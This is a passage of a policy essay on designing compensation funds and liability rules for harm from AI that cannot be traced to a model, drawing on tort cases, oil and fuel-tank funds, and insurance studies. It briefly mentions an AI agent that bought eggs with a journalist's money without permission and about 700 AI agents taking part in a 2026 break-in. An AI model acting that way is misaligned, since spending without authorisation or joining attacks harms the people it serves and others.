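A compensation fund could require proof of which model caused a loss, proof only that some AI model caused it, or no proof that AI was involved. With a looser rule, the fund would pay more genuine victims of AI, but also more people whose losses had nothing to do with AI.

### What the victim has to prove

A fund that required victims to prove which model harmed them would pay few false claims, but it would also reject almost all honest ones. Investigators can rarely trace an output to a particular altered copy, so most claimants who could meet the requirement would already have a company to sue. Even a victim who identifies the model may have to show whether it had been altered. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, on product liability, which would treat developers of frontier models as manufacturers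 "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". A victim who has never seen the copy the thief used can't show whether anyone altered it.

If the fund required proof only that some AI model was responsible, it would work like the oil funds, which pay for spills from unidentified ships. This would help the teenager in the fake sexual pictures. She knows she never posed for them, and an expert can examine the files, though someone may have made them with ordinary editing software. The pensioner would have a harder time proving her claim because she has only her memory of a voice. The rule would favour people who record their calls, and the most convincing imitations might leave the least evidence. It would also tempt victims of ordinary scams to say that the caller sounded exactly like a relative.

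It is also unclear how much AI must be involved for a claim to qualify. Suppose a thief rings the pensioner in his own voice but has a chatbot write his script. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*), and some of them presumably use it to commit fraud. If any use of AI counts, the fund may pay for a large part of all fraud. If the fund pays only when the fraud would have failed without AI, officials have to guess whether the pensioner would have believed a script written without it.

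British banks avoid these questions because they repay victims of bank-transfer fraud whatever tools the thief used. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, describes two other schemes that don't require proof that AI was used. Singapore divides losses from deepfake "and similar" fraud among banks, telephone companies and customers. Australia is introducing duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and report scams. Neither scheme guarantees repayment to every victim. Singapore's rules mainly cover customers who give away their login details because of a fake website or message, so the pensioner, who sent the money herself after a telephone call, would get nothing.

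Not requiring claimants to prove that AI was used makes claims easier to check but greatly increases their number. In 2025, Americans reported about 23 times as much fraud overall as AI-related fraud. AI companies would have a strong objection to paying for all fraud, while banks and telephone companies would have a weaker one because they carry the payments and the calls.

The table applies each rule to four people, assuming that the fund covers their kind of loss. The neighbour lost $10,000 to a man who convincingly imitated her grandson.

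| Victim | Must prove which model | Must prove AI | Needn't prove AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient misled by a named chatbot | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Teenager in fake sexual pictures | Probably not paid | Usually paid | Paid |
| Pensioner | Not paid | Paid only with evidence such as a recording | Paid |
| Pensioner's neighbour | Not paid | Not paid, unless she blames AI and officials believe her | Paid |

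A fund can still ask which model was involved without making payment depend on the answer. It needs that information to set charges according to risk, and combining many incomplete claims may reveal a pattern that no single victim could see.

### Why pay the pensioner and not her neighbour

The neighbour lost as much as the pensioner, was no more careless and is no more likely to find the thief. If only the pensioner is compensated, the neighbour can fairly ask why the thief's equipment should matter. Funds for victims of violent crime don't base payments on which weapon was used.

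The best reply is that a levy charges AI companies for harm that their products help to cause, and they did nothing to cause the neighbour's loss. British motor insurers pay for pedestrians knocked down by unknown drivers but not by unknown cyclists, and it would be odd to make them pay for both. People who benefit from free model weights also have some reason to compensate those whom the models hurt.

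This reply works only if AI companies finance the fund. Taxpayers have no closer connection to the pensioner's loss than to her neighbour's, so it would be hard to justify a tax-financed fund that paid her and refused her neighbour.

AI companies could also dispute how much fraud their products add. Suppose 1,000 people in one state lose $10,000 each to impostor calls in a year, 400 of them to callers who used cloned voices. If thieves without AI would have robbed 800 people anyway, AI was involved in $4 million of the losses but added only $2 million, and the companies would prefer to pay the smaller sum. But nobody can observe how many thefts would have happened without AI, so a legislature would probably have to start from the number of thefts that involved AI.

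Some American lawmakers want harsher penalties for fraud committed with AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, announced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2025), would raise the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud to between $1 million and $2 million, with prison terms of up to 20 to 30 years if the thief used AI. The use of AI doesn't increase the victims' need for money, though a more dangerous method may deserve a longer sentence. Prosecutors also have an easier task than the pensioner, because by the time of a trial they have a suspect and perhaps his computer.

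Victims would compete with other groups for any money that Congress raised from AI companies. None of the proposals that Fortune (2026) describes would pay victims of AI misuse. Part of the revenue from Senator Ron Wyden's excise tax would help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in them.

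### Sharing liability by market share

Courts have sometimes let victims recover damages without proving which defendant harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man and a shot hit his eye, but nobody could tell which hunter had fired it. California's highest court made each hunter liable for the whole loss unless he could show that the other had fired the shot.

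In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court adapted that idea to a whole industry. Judith Sindell blamed her bladder tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and a generation later Sindell couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. She sued a handful of the companies, but holding each of them liable for the whole loss, as in the hunters' case, seemed unfair because the actual manufacturer might not be among those she sued.

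The court held, by four votes to three, that Sindell could go ahead if she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then owe a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it couldn't have made those pills. One company had already left the case because it made no DES until after Sindell was born. She was asking for $1 million in compensation. If she had won the full amount, a company with 30 per cent of the market would have owed $300,000. The court didn't say how large a substantial share must be, but in a later DES case it decided that suing one company with 10 per cent of the market wasn't enough.

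The court reasoned that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. That is true only if every company's pills were equally dangerous. In *Bockrath v. Aldrich Chemical* (1999), the same court described *Sindell* as a rule for "a uniform product", and AI models are not uniform. A developer with 30 per cent of all downloads may have caused no voice fraud if its models only write text. Even two copies of the same speech model may differ greatly once someone has altered one of them.

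Sindell also knew that the drug was DES, but the pensioner would have to prove that a voice model was involved before a court could divide the damages among developers of voice models. She would also face the negligence problem. The court in *Sindell* was choosing between an innocent victim and companies accused of selling a drug they should have known was dangerous, whereas a speech developer may have taken every reasonable precaution.

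If companies were allowed to clear themselves, one that keeps its model private could perhaps use its records to show that its service never produced the pensioner's call, but an open-weight developer couldn't. Once the private companies had cleared themselves, the open-weight developers would be left to divide the loss, even if the thief had used a private company's service through a stolen account that nobody noticed.

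Justice Frank Richardson, who dissented in *Sindell*, objected that the cost would fall on whichever manufacturers a California court could reach. That objection is stronger for AI because some developers are foreign. He also thought the decision treated DES victims better than ordinary victims, who know who hurt them but bear the risk that the person can't be found or can't pay. The pensioner's neighbour could make a similar complaint.

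A levy avoids most of these difficulties. Market-share liability is in effect a levy that judges impose after the harm, one lawsuit at a time. A legislature can set the shares in advance, adjust them for risk and charge companies that no victim has sued.

### Presumptions

The vaccine injury table lets victims rely on a presumption instead of proving causation. Haykel suggests a presumption of liability for lawsuits over AI agents. It would apply to the developer if a victim showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and that this had injured her. The developer could rebut it by showing that it had followed the standards or, where none existed, that it had kept reasonable safeguards in place. Hilbert favours a similar presumption that a system was defective, and would reduce the developer's share of the blame when somebody else removed the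 safeguards.

These presumptions help a victim who knows which system hurt her, but the pensioner needs a presumption that AI was involved at all. A fund could adopt one for any call that imitated a particular relative, if recordings of that relative's voice were publicly available and the victim reported the theft within a week. The pensioner would qualify because her grandson had posted videos online, and her neighbour would also qualify if the neighbour's own grandson had done the same.

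Finding someone to dispute the claim is harder. The government does so in the vaccine programme, but if no thief or developer is known, a fund would have to investigate claims itself. If it never did, anyone who learned the list of conditions could file a claim that appeared to meet them.

### Paying in proportion to the odds

Suppose 1,000 victims have each lost $10,000, and the best available evidence suggests a 40 per cent chance that AI caused each loss. A court normally requires a cause to be more likely than not, so no victim would be paid, although AI probably caused about 400 of the losses. If the chance were 60 per cent, the fund would pay all 1,000 victims in full under the same rule, spending $10 million on about $6 million of AI-caused loss.

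A fund could instead multiply each loss by the chance that AI caused it. If 1,000 victims each lost $10,000 and the chance was 40 per cent, each would get $4,000. The fund would pay $4 million, which is the expected loss from AI, so the companies that finance it would pay about the right total. But every victim would get the wrong amount, because each should have received either $10,000 or nothing. About $1.6 million would go to the 400 people whom thieves robbed with AI, and $2.4 million to the other 600.

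Better evidence would send more of the money to the right people. Say 200 of the victims have recordings that raise their chance to 90 per cent, while the chance for the other 800 is 27.5 per cent.

| Rule | 200 victims with recordings | 800 victims without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $10,000 each | Nothing | $2 million |
| Proportional payment | $9,000 each | $2,750 each | $4 million |

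The more-likely-than-not rule would pay nothing to about 220 people whom AI harmed, because they had no recording. Proportional payment would give them something, but it would make a forged recording worth an extra $6,250.

The method depends on an estimate, which officials could make by having experts test a random sample of recorded calls, though people who record calls may not be typical victims. In this example each percentage point is worth $100,000, so AI companies and victims' groups would both have reason to dispute the figure. Officials would also have to revise it as thieves changed their methods.

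Part payment can be unpopular. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that a negligent employer owed a mesothelioma victim only the part of the damages that matched its share of the asbestos risk. Victims whose other employers had closed could no longer recover everything from the one that remained. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within three months. A government that paid robbed pensioners 40 per cent of their money could expect similar pressure, even though they would usually get nothing otherwise.

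### Which losses to cover, and how much to pay

The best test of causation depends partly on the kind of loss. Medical records can prove an injury, and bank records can prove that money left an account, although not that a thief took it. A fund could refuse claims below about $500 because they might cost more to check than to pay.

Victims of fake sexual pictures rarely have bills or receipts to prove a financial loss, so a fixed payment would suit them better than one that depends on such proof. The sum might be larger if the pictures spread widely or the victim was a child. A fixed payment would also spare victims from having to describe their distress to an official who would decide how much to award.

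Business losses could leave little money for other victims. If an attack closed a factory for a week and cost its owner $50 million, that claim would be 5,000 times the pensioner's. Large firms can pay for better security and are more likely to find insurance, even if some insurers now exclude AI. A fund could reasonably exclude large firms but cover very small businesses, whose owners may lose their savings as well as the business.

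A cap controls the cost of each claim but hurts the people with the largest losses. A $50,000 cap would cover the pensioner's loss in full. Older Americans who reported AI-related fraud lost about $112,000 on average, and someone with that loss would recover less than half of it.

The fund would also need a rule for victims with other cover. Suppose the pensioner's home insurance pays $4,000. The fund could pay the remaining $6,000, which would keep the levy lower but leave her insurer's customers bearing part of the cost. Or it could pay the full $10,000 and let the insurer take back its $4,000, so the AI industry would bear the whole loss. The second option would be fairer if AI caused the theft, but if the cause is uncertain, it makes more sense for insurance to pay first.

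### Lawsuits, deadlines and money recovered later

Many compensation funds make victims give up their right to sue when they accept payment. Here, the victim would be giving up a claim against someone she can't name, without being able to judge what it is worth. She could instead transfer the claim to the fund, up to the amount the fund paid her, and keep the right to sue for the rest. Whoever harmed her would then gain nothing from her accepting the payment.

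A deadline of one year from the harm would suit bank fraud, which victims usually notice quickly, but it would unfairly bar a claim from someone who discovered at 25 that fake pictures of her had been circulating since she was 16. Counting the year from discovery solves this, with a longer final limit so that the fund can eventually close its books.

Recourse is harder to arrange when the fund has paid only part of a loss. Haykel points to America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays promptly when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Suppose an AI fund pays the pensioner $4,000 of her $10,000, and two years later the police recover $3,000 of her money from the thief. She ends up with $7,000 if she keeps it, but only $4,000 if the fund takes it. She should have first claim on recovered money until her whole loss is covered, because otherwise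 the fund would take money that she could have kept if the fund didn't exist.

### When one event empties the fund

A fund that raises $330 million a year could pay 33,000 claims of $10,000, before running costs. An attack on hospitals that caused $2 billion in injuries would exhaust it. If the fund paid claims in the order they arrived, the best-organised victims would take all the money. Dividing a year's income among the hospital victims in proportion to their losses would give each of them 16.5 cents on the dollar and leave nothing for that year's fraud victims.

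The oil funds deal with this by paying in stages. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, claimants at first received only 15 per cent of their approved losses, because nobody knew how large the total would be. An AI fund could also pay in stages, borrow against future levies, or limit what it pays for each event.

A limit on compensation for each event is hard to apply when the culprits are unknown. If 20,000 people lose money to cloned voices in one month, one gang may have robbed them all, or 500 gangs may have robbed 40 each. Unless officials can identify the thieves, they can't tell how many events took place. A yearly limit for each kind of harm would be cruder, but officials wouldn't have to count events to apply it.

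### The published designs

Several scholars have published designs for AI compensation funds. A 2024 journal article proposes one for the European Union. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes "guarantee schemes" modelled on those that repay customers when a bank fails. Pearl's *Compensation at the Crossroads* sets out a fund for self-driving car crashes. Haykel's report, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses no-fault schemes for AI agents without settling on one.

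| Design | What it covers | Who pays | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 article | Death, injury and recognised psychological harm from high-risk AI systems | The system's provider, or its distributor if the provider is outside the EU | Whether the fund would weaken prevention |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Harm that nobody could foresee, or that is too costly or complex to sue over | AI companies, by compulsory risk-based charges in advance | Limits on cover |
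| Pearl | Injury and death from fully self-driving vehicles | Buyer and seller, by a tax on each vehicle | How much to pay for pain and distress |
| Haykel | Listed harms from AI agents, possibly including financial and business loss | Industry contributions | The list of harms, the payments and the rates |

None of them contains a rule for a stranger who runs an altered open-weight model, and each would treat the pensioner differently.

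The 2024 article would remove the need to prove a defect, which would speed up claims. But the victim would still have to connect her injury to a high-risk system, a category in EU law that covers uses such as medical devices. A general speech model is unlikely to qualify, and the fund would leave claims for stolen money to the ordinary courts. An unknown attacker who shut down a hospital might also have used a model outside the category, even if patients were badly hurt.

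Pearl's proposed fund for self-driving car crashes can rely on the wrecked car to identify the manufacturer. A victim would have to apply to the fund before suing, and would give up her claim against the car's maker, designer and programmer only if she accepted the fund's offer. She could still sue others, such as a human driver who helped cause the crash. Pearl estimates payments of about $2 billion a year, or $270 per car if Americans buy 7.4 million self-driving cars annually. Manufacturers that refuse to pay the tax get no protection, and their victims must sue in the ordinary way. If an AI model couldn't be identified, officials couldn't tell whether its developer had paid the tax, so they would need a different rule for deciding who could claim.

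One pilot Haykel suggests comes closer to the pensioner's kind of loss. It would cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum size by AI financial agents. The report's example is an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. The pensioner's case differs because she authorised her payment and had no agent working for her. Haykel argues that officials would need to check only that harm had occurred and that it belonged to a covered category. But if the category is harm by AI agents, officials would have to find out whether an AI agent was involved.

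Guarantee schemes offer the most promising route to compensation for untraceable harm. They would pay when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated, which arguably covers a claim against an unknown thief. Erdélyi and Erdélyi mainly want the schemes to help victims of failures that nobody could have foreseen, however, and voice-cloning fraud is easy to foresee. They also propose a separate scheme for each sector, such as healthcare or finance, funded by that sector's companies, and a thief with a voice model belongs to no sector. The pensioner's claim might go to the banking scheme because the money passed through a bank, or to a new scheme for model developers.

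Erdélyi and Erdélyi also thought in 2020 that a crisis large enough to empty such a scheme was "a highly remote possibility", so they saw little need to collect more from companies after a disaster. That view is harder to accept since about 700 AI agents took part in a single break-in in 2026. Their schemes would need a plan for very large losses, as well as a rule for cases where the person who caused the loss is unknown.

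## How care changes when someone else pays for the harm

A compensation fund creates moral hazard among people who cause harm only if they would otherwise have expected to pay. Economists have a well-developed theory of people who can't pay for the harm they cause, and have tested parts of it on petrol stations, oil wells and car insurance. No one appears to have made comparable measurements for AI.

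### Why someone with few assets skips a cheap precaution

Suppose an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 3 would cut the chance to 4 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the average loss from 10 to 4, a saving of 6 for a cost of 3. A person who has to pay for any harm he causes, and can afford to, will take it.

A person with assets of 10 can't lose more than 10. If a precaution costs 3 and cuts his average loss from 1 to 0.4, he won't take it, because he would spend 3 to save 0.6. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) turned this reasoning into the standard model. Shavell counts anyone who can't pay in full as judgment-proof, including people who can pay part. Someone with $30,000, for example, will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

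In the model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *L* is the loss and *y* is the person's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the average loss. If the person is strictly liable, has less than *L* and is indifferent to risk, he minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. He therefore takes too little care, and if he has very few assets he takes none.

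Negligence law works better than strict liability here, provided courts know what reasonable care is. Under negligence, a person who takes reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so he saves his whole expected payment, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes a payment less likely.

| Assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does he spend 3 on the precaution? |
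|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| 40 | 2.4 | 4 | Only under negligence |
| 60 | 3.6 | 6 | Yes |
| 100 or more | 6 | 10 | Yes |

The injurer needs assets of more than 50 to take the precaution under strict liability, but only 30 under negligence. Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion in assets buys better safeguards under negligence for the same reason. Shavell assumes that care takes effort, not money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) shows that this assumption affects the comparison between the two rules, since victims can't collect money already spent on care.

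People with few assets may also do things they shouldn't do at all. If the activity is worth 2 to the person who owns 10, he goes ahead because he expects to lose only 1, while everyone else expects to lose the other 9. Even with the precaution, the activity would cost society 7 on average, more than the 2 it is worth to him.

### Adding the chance of being caught

A rich person may also expect to pay nothing, if nobody can find him. Economists have often used the same terms for both problems, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the "disappearing defendant", who escapes, from the judgment-proof one, who gets caught and can't pay. Both enter the same formula:

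*saving from a precaution = fall in the chance of harm × chance of being made to pay × the loss or his assets, whichever is smaller*

For a rich person whom victims can always trace, the precaution saves 0.06 × 1 × 100, or 6. If victims can trace him only a quarter of the time, the saving falls to 1.5 and he skips the precaution. A court could restore his incentive by charging him 400 whenever he is traced, but this works only if he has 400. For someone whom victims can trace one time in a hundred, the charge would have to be 10,000.

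That person saves only 0.06 by taking the precaution, even with assets of 100. He behaves like someone who always gets caught but has assets of only 1. An anonymous user of an open-weight model is in much the same position, however much money he has.

The formula doesn't include what the victim receives, so if a fund pays her 100, the anonymous person still saves 0.06 by taking care. A fund that investigates claims could raise his chance of being caught from 1 to 3 per cent. His saving would then rise to 0.18, still far below the cost of 3.

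The thief who steals from the pensioner causes harm on purpose, so he is deciding whether to steal, not how careful to be. If he has a 1 per cent chance of having to repay $10,000, he will repay $100 on average. Shavell points out that the threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but the police still have to find them.

### The standard remedies and when they fail

**Compulsory insurance.** The person with assets of 10 has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily. He expects to lose only 1 if uninsured, while full cover at a fair price would cost him 10 without the precaution or 4 with it. If the law makes him buy full cover and the insurer can see whether he takes the precaution, he will spend 3 on it to cut his premium by 6. He will give up the activity if it isn't worth the 7 he would pay for the precaution and premium together.

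Compulsory insurance can reduce care if the insurer can't see what the insured person does. An uninsured person with assets of 60 takes a precaution that saves him 3.6. With full cover at a price that doesn't depend on his conduct, the same precaution saves him nothing. Insurers can check whether a power plant has installed a safety device more easily than whether it trains its staff well, so insurance may lead the plant to improve its equipment but train its staff less well.

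One advantage of insurance over fines is that an insurer collects its premium before any accident happens. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape a fine after an accident by going bankrupt.

A government can require minimum assets of anyone who takes part in a risky activity, but this excludes some people who would have behaved well. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but causes only about $100,000 on average. Requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude some who would gladly have paid the $100,000. Shavell returns to this problem in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Kim and Koh, however, find in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that banning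 judgment-proof people altogether can be the best policy if care affects how bad an accident is rather than how likely it is.

A bond is money, or a guarantee from another company, that a firm provides in advance and loses if it doesn't pay for harm it causes. A strictly liable person with no other assets would need to post a bond of more than 50 for the precaution to be worth taking. A smaller bond may compensate some victims without changing what he does. Even a large bond is useless if nobody can tell whose bond to take.

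The law often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. Shavell thinks extending liability to a richer party in this way reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the person who causes the harm. An employer can retrain a careless driver or take away his keys, but an original developer has no similar control over a stranger who has downloaded its model.

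Governments can also impose safety rules directly. These help if officials know which precautions to require, but firms that follow the rules still don't pay for the remaining harm, so they may do too much of a risky activity.

Shavell treats compensating victims as a separate problem, which victims' own insurance or a public fund can solve. If compulsory insurance would make the people who cause accidents less careful, he suggests that compulsory insurance for victims may be a better way to compensate them. A fund for untraceable harm can likewise pay victims without insuring wrongdoers.

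### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, American regulators began requiring petrol stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Many stations were small businesses, and a serious leak could cost more than a station would ever earn. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to clean up leaks and compensate other people for damage. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting. Fuel taxes covered most of the cost.

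By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required tank owners to have private insurance from July 1995. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One insurer's later prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

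*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
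| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leak rates fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. That amounts to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and about $400 million less in clean-up costs.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open, where owners removed more of their old tanks. The other half came from sites that closed. The sites Michigan lost had been more likely to leak, though it didn't lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois did. Risk-based prices seem to have changed both how owners behaved and which owners stayed in business.

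The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its policy, so anything else that happened in Michigan after 1995 could have affected the result. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, which gave it more room to improve. Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, though Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because inspections were frequent and the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day. They wanted someone to repeat the study in the nine other states that closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007.

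In theory, the state funds could have refused to pay for owners who broke the safety rules. A federal official told the researchers that administrators didn't necessarily refuse, because owners and legislators had come to see payment as a right and because refusing would leave the pollution in the ground. An AI fund would face the same difficulty if it tried to discipline a careless company by refusing to pay its victims.

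### Bonds for oil producers in Texas

When an oil well stops producing, its owner is supposed to seal it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak methane. Small producers in Texas could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well to the state. A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond or buy similar protection. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose a later one.

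Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare firms before and after the change. More than 8,000 firms had reported production in the six years before it. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives these estimates:

- The share of firms leaving the industry in a year rose by 5 to 6 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 per cent left in the year the rule took effect, while the rate for the largest fifth barely moved.
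- Firms that left abandoned about 65 per cent fewer wells for each lease they had operated.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 per cent.
- Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69 per cent for each active drilling rig, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

Output from the smallest 80 per cent of firms fell by about 5 per cent, and most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, as the theory predicts, since large firms already had plenty to lose.

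The evidence on orphan wells is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to particular firms, so the statewide fall may not have come from the firms that had to post new bonds. The counts of blowouts and violations are also compared before and after June 2001, when the law passed. Nobody had to comply until some months later. Boomhower found that the other changes to Texas oil rules in those years were mostly procedural and unlikely to explain the results.

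According to the Sierra Club, which later argued for larger bonds, a firm with ten wells had to post only $25,000, when plugging a single well cost about $23,000 on average. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. Bonds that small can't have made many firms expect to pay the full cost of clean-up. They may have worked mainly because another company had to check the firm's finances and record before vouching for it, and charged more if either was poor.

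Later research on oil wells shows how firms can get round such rules. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines what happens when firms sell wells to each other. The study followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, sold wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that hadn't changed hands. The gap was larger when the buyer was small.

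Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep a low-producing well running for longer. But a large firm can also escape a clean-up bill by selling the well to a buyer that will never be able to pay it. An AI company could similarly avoid paying for harm by having a subsidiary with few assets train and release its riskiest models. A law could prevent this by making the parent company liable too, or by requiring a bond before release.

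### Insured drivers and road deaths

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) tested whether insurance makes drivers careless, which might seem unlikely because drivers risk their own lives when they drive badly. They used data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. During those years, many states made insurance compulsory, and sixteen adopted no-fault rules, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and victims have less right to sue.

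Compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. Cohen and Dehejia looked only at changes in insurance that the laws had caused (an instrumental-variables method), to avoid confusing the effect of insurance on accidents with the effect of accidents on people's decisions to insure. They estimated that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2 per cent.

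That estimate needs some caution. Based on the two figures together, compulsory insurance should have raised deaths by about 5 per cent, but when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths directly, the effect was, in their words, "somewhat equivocal". They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would have hidden some of the harm.

The result is clearer for no-fault rules that limit lawsuits. States with these rules had about 6 per cent more road deaths than they would have had with compulsory insurance alone. Earlier studies had conflicting results. Landes found more deaths in 1982, Zador and Lund found fewer in 1986 with more years of data, and others found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia argue that these studies did not separate the effects of no-fault rules from those of compulsory insurance, which states usually introduced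 at the same time.

Knowledge at Wharton also describes research that estimated death rates to be 5.5 to 9.9 per cent higher under no-fault than under ordinary liability. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, links increases in compulsory minimum cover to higher death rates. Given the earlier disagreement, the evidence that an effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

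None of this is evidence against funds for hit-and-run victims. No-fault rules reduced what identified drivers could expect to pay, but a fund can't do the same for drivers who escape, because they already expected to pay nothing.

### Whose behaviour an AI fund could change

Everyone in these studies had a tank, a well or a car that officials could find and an insurer could price. The thief who stole from the pensioner has nothing comparable, but a fund could still change the behaviour of businesses that deploy AI, companies that host or rent out computing, original developers, and possible victims.

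**Deployers.** Michigan's old fund paid bills that known station owners would otherwise have owed. An AI fund would create the same problem if it took over the liabilities of hospitals or software firms for a flat fee. The fuel-tank results suggest charging these deployers according to risk or leaving them liable. For a small firm whose agent manages its customers' computers, an insurer could check which systems the agent can reach, whether a person approves its riskier actions and whether the firm keeps logs. Unlike a tank's walls, the model behind an agent can be replaced in an afternoon, so the insurer would need to know about the change and be able to reprice the cover.

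Compulsory AI insurance would also require a way to find the people who must buy it. Making car insurance compulsory reduced the uninsured share by less than a fifth. Requiring owners to show proof of insurance when they registered a car cut that share by a further 1.7 percentage points. Without a similar register for AI, compulsory insurance would mostly reach businesses whose customers ask to see a certificate.

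Hosting sites and cloud providers meet Shavell's conditions for extending liability better than most, because they often have money and some control over their users. But a levy gives them no reason to use that control unless the amount they pay depends on what they do.

Suppose a cloud provider could spend $100,000 a year on identity checks that would prevent $300,000 of fraud. If it has to pay for fraud committed on its machines, it will run the checks. If the whole industry covers the fraud through a shared levy and the provider pays a tenth, the checks save it only $30,000, so it won't run them. To charge the provider for fraud committed on its machines, officials would have to trace each case to those machines, though they wouldn't have to identify the culprit.

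A charge that arrives years after release can affect how the original developer tests a model and chooses its training data only if the developer expects the charge and expects to be around to pay it. If the charge falls when independent tests show lower risk, those tests would have to include altered copies of the model. Otherwise, a developer could earn a discount for safeguards that others can remove.

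**Possible victims.** Shavell's model assumes that victims can't prevent accidents, but the pensioner could have agreed on a password with her grandson. Suppose she would pay $5 to avoid the trouble of setting one up, and that having it cuts her chance of losing $10,000 from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. The password saves her $15 on average if she bears the whole loss, but nothing if a fund repays it all. For the password to be worth the trouble, she would have to bear about a third of the loss, or $3,300, which could be a disaster for her.

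Few people make such calculations, and even someone who expects to get her money back has good reason to avoid the fright and the paperwork. A fund could refuse to pay only those who ignored a specific warning, as British banks can. This would give people some reason to be careful without leaving victims with a third of the loss. Banks may also be better able than victims to prevent the theft. If the pensioner's bank delayed an unusual payment for a day and told her to ring her grandson on his usual number, she would probably find out in time that he was safe.

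## How each design affects the decision to release weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of every copy, whereas petrol stations and oil producers keep control of their tanks and wells. The developer's most important precaution is therefore deciding whether to publish and in what form. A compensation scheme affects that decision only by changing what the developer expects to pay, so two schemes that pay victims equally well can lead to very different release decisions.

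### Three ways to release one model

Suppose a company has trained a capable model. It can keep the weights private and sell access, publish the weights as they are, or publish them after spending more time and money on safeguards, by removing dangerous material from the training data and testing altered copies. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | Closed | Open without safeguards | Open with safeguards |
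|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Benefit to others | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Uncompensated harm | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| Total for society | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Open release earns the developer more because outsiders improve the model and some of them buy the developer's other services. Safeguards cost the developer 10 but halve the harm, so society does best when the developer releases the weights with safeguards. A fund that pays victims moves their losses to whoever finances it. Apart from its running costs, the fund changes the total for society only if it changes what the developer does.

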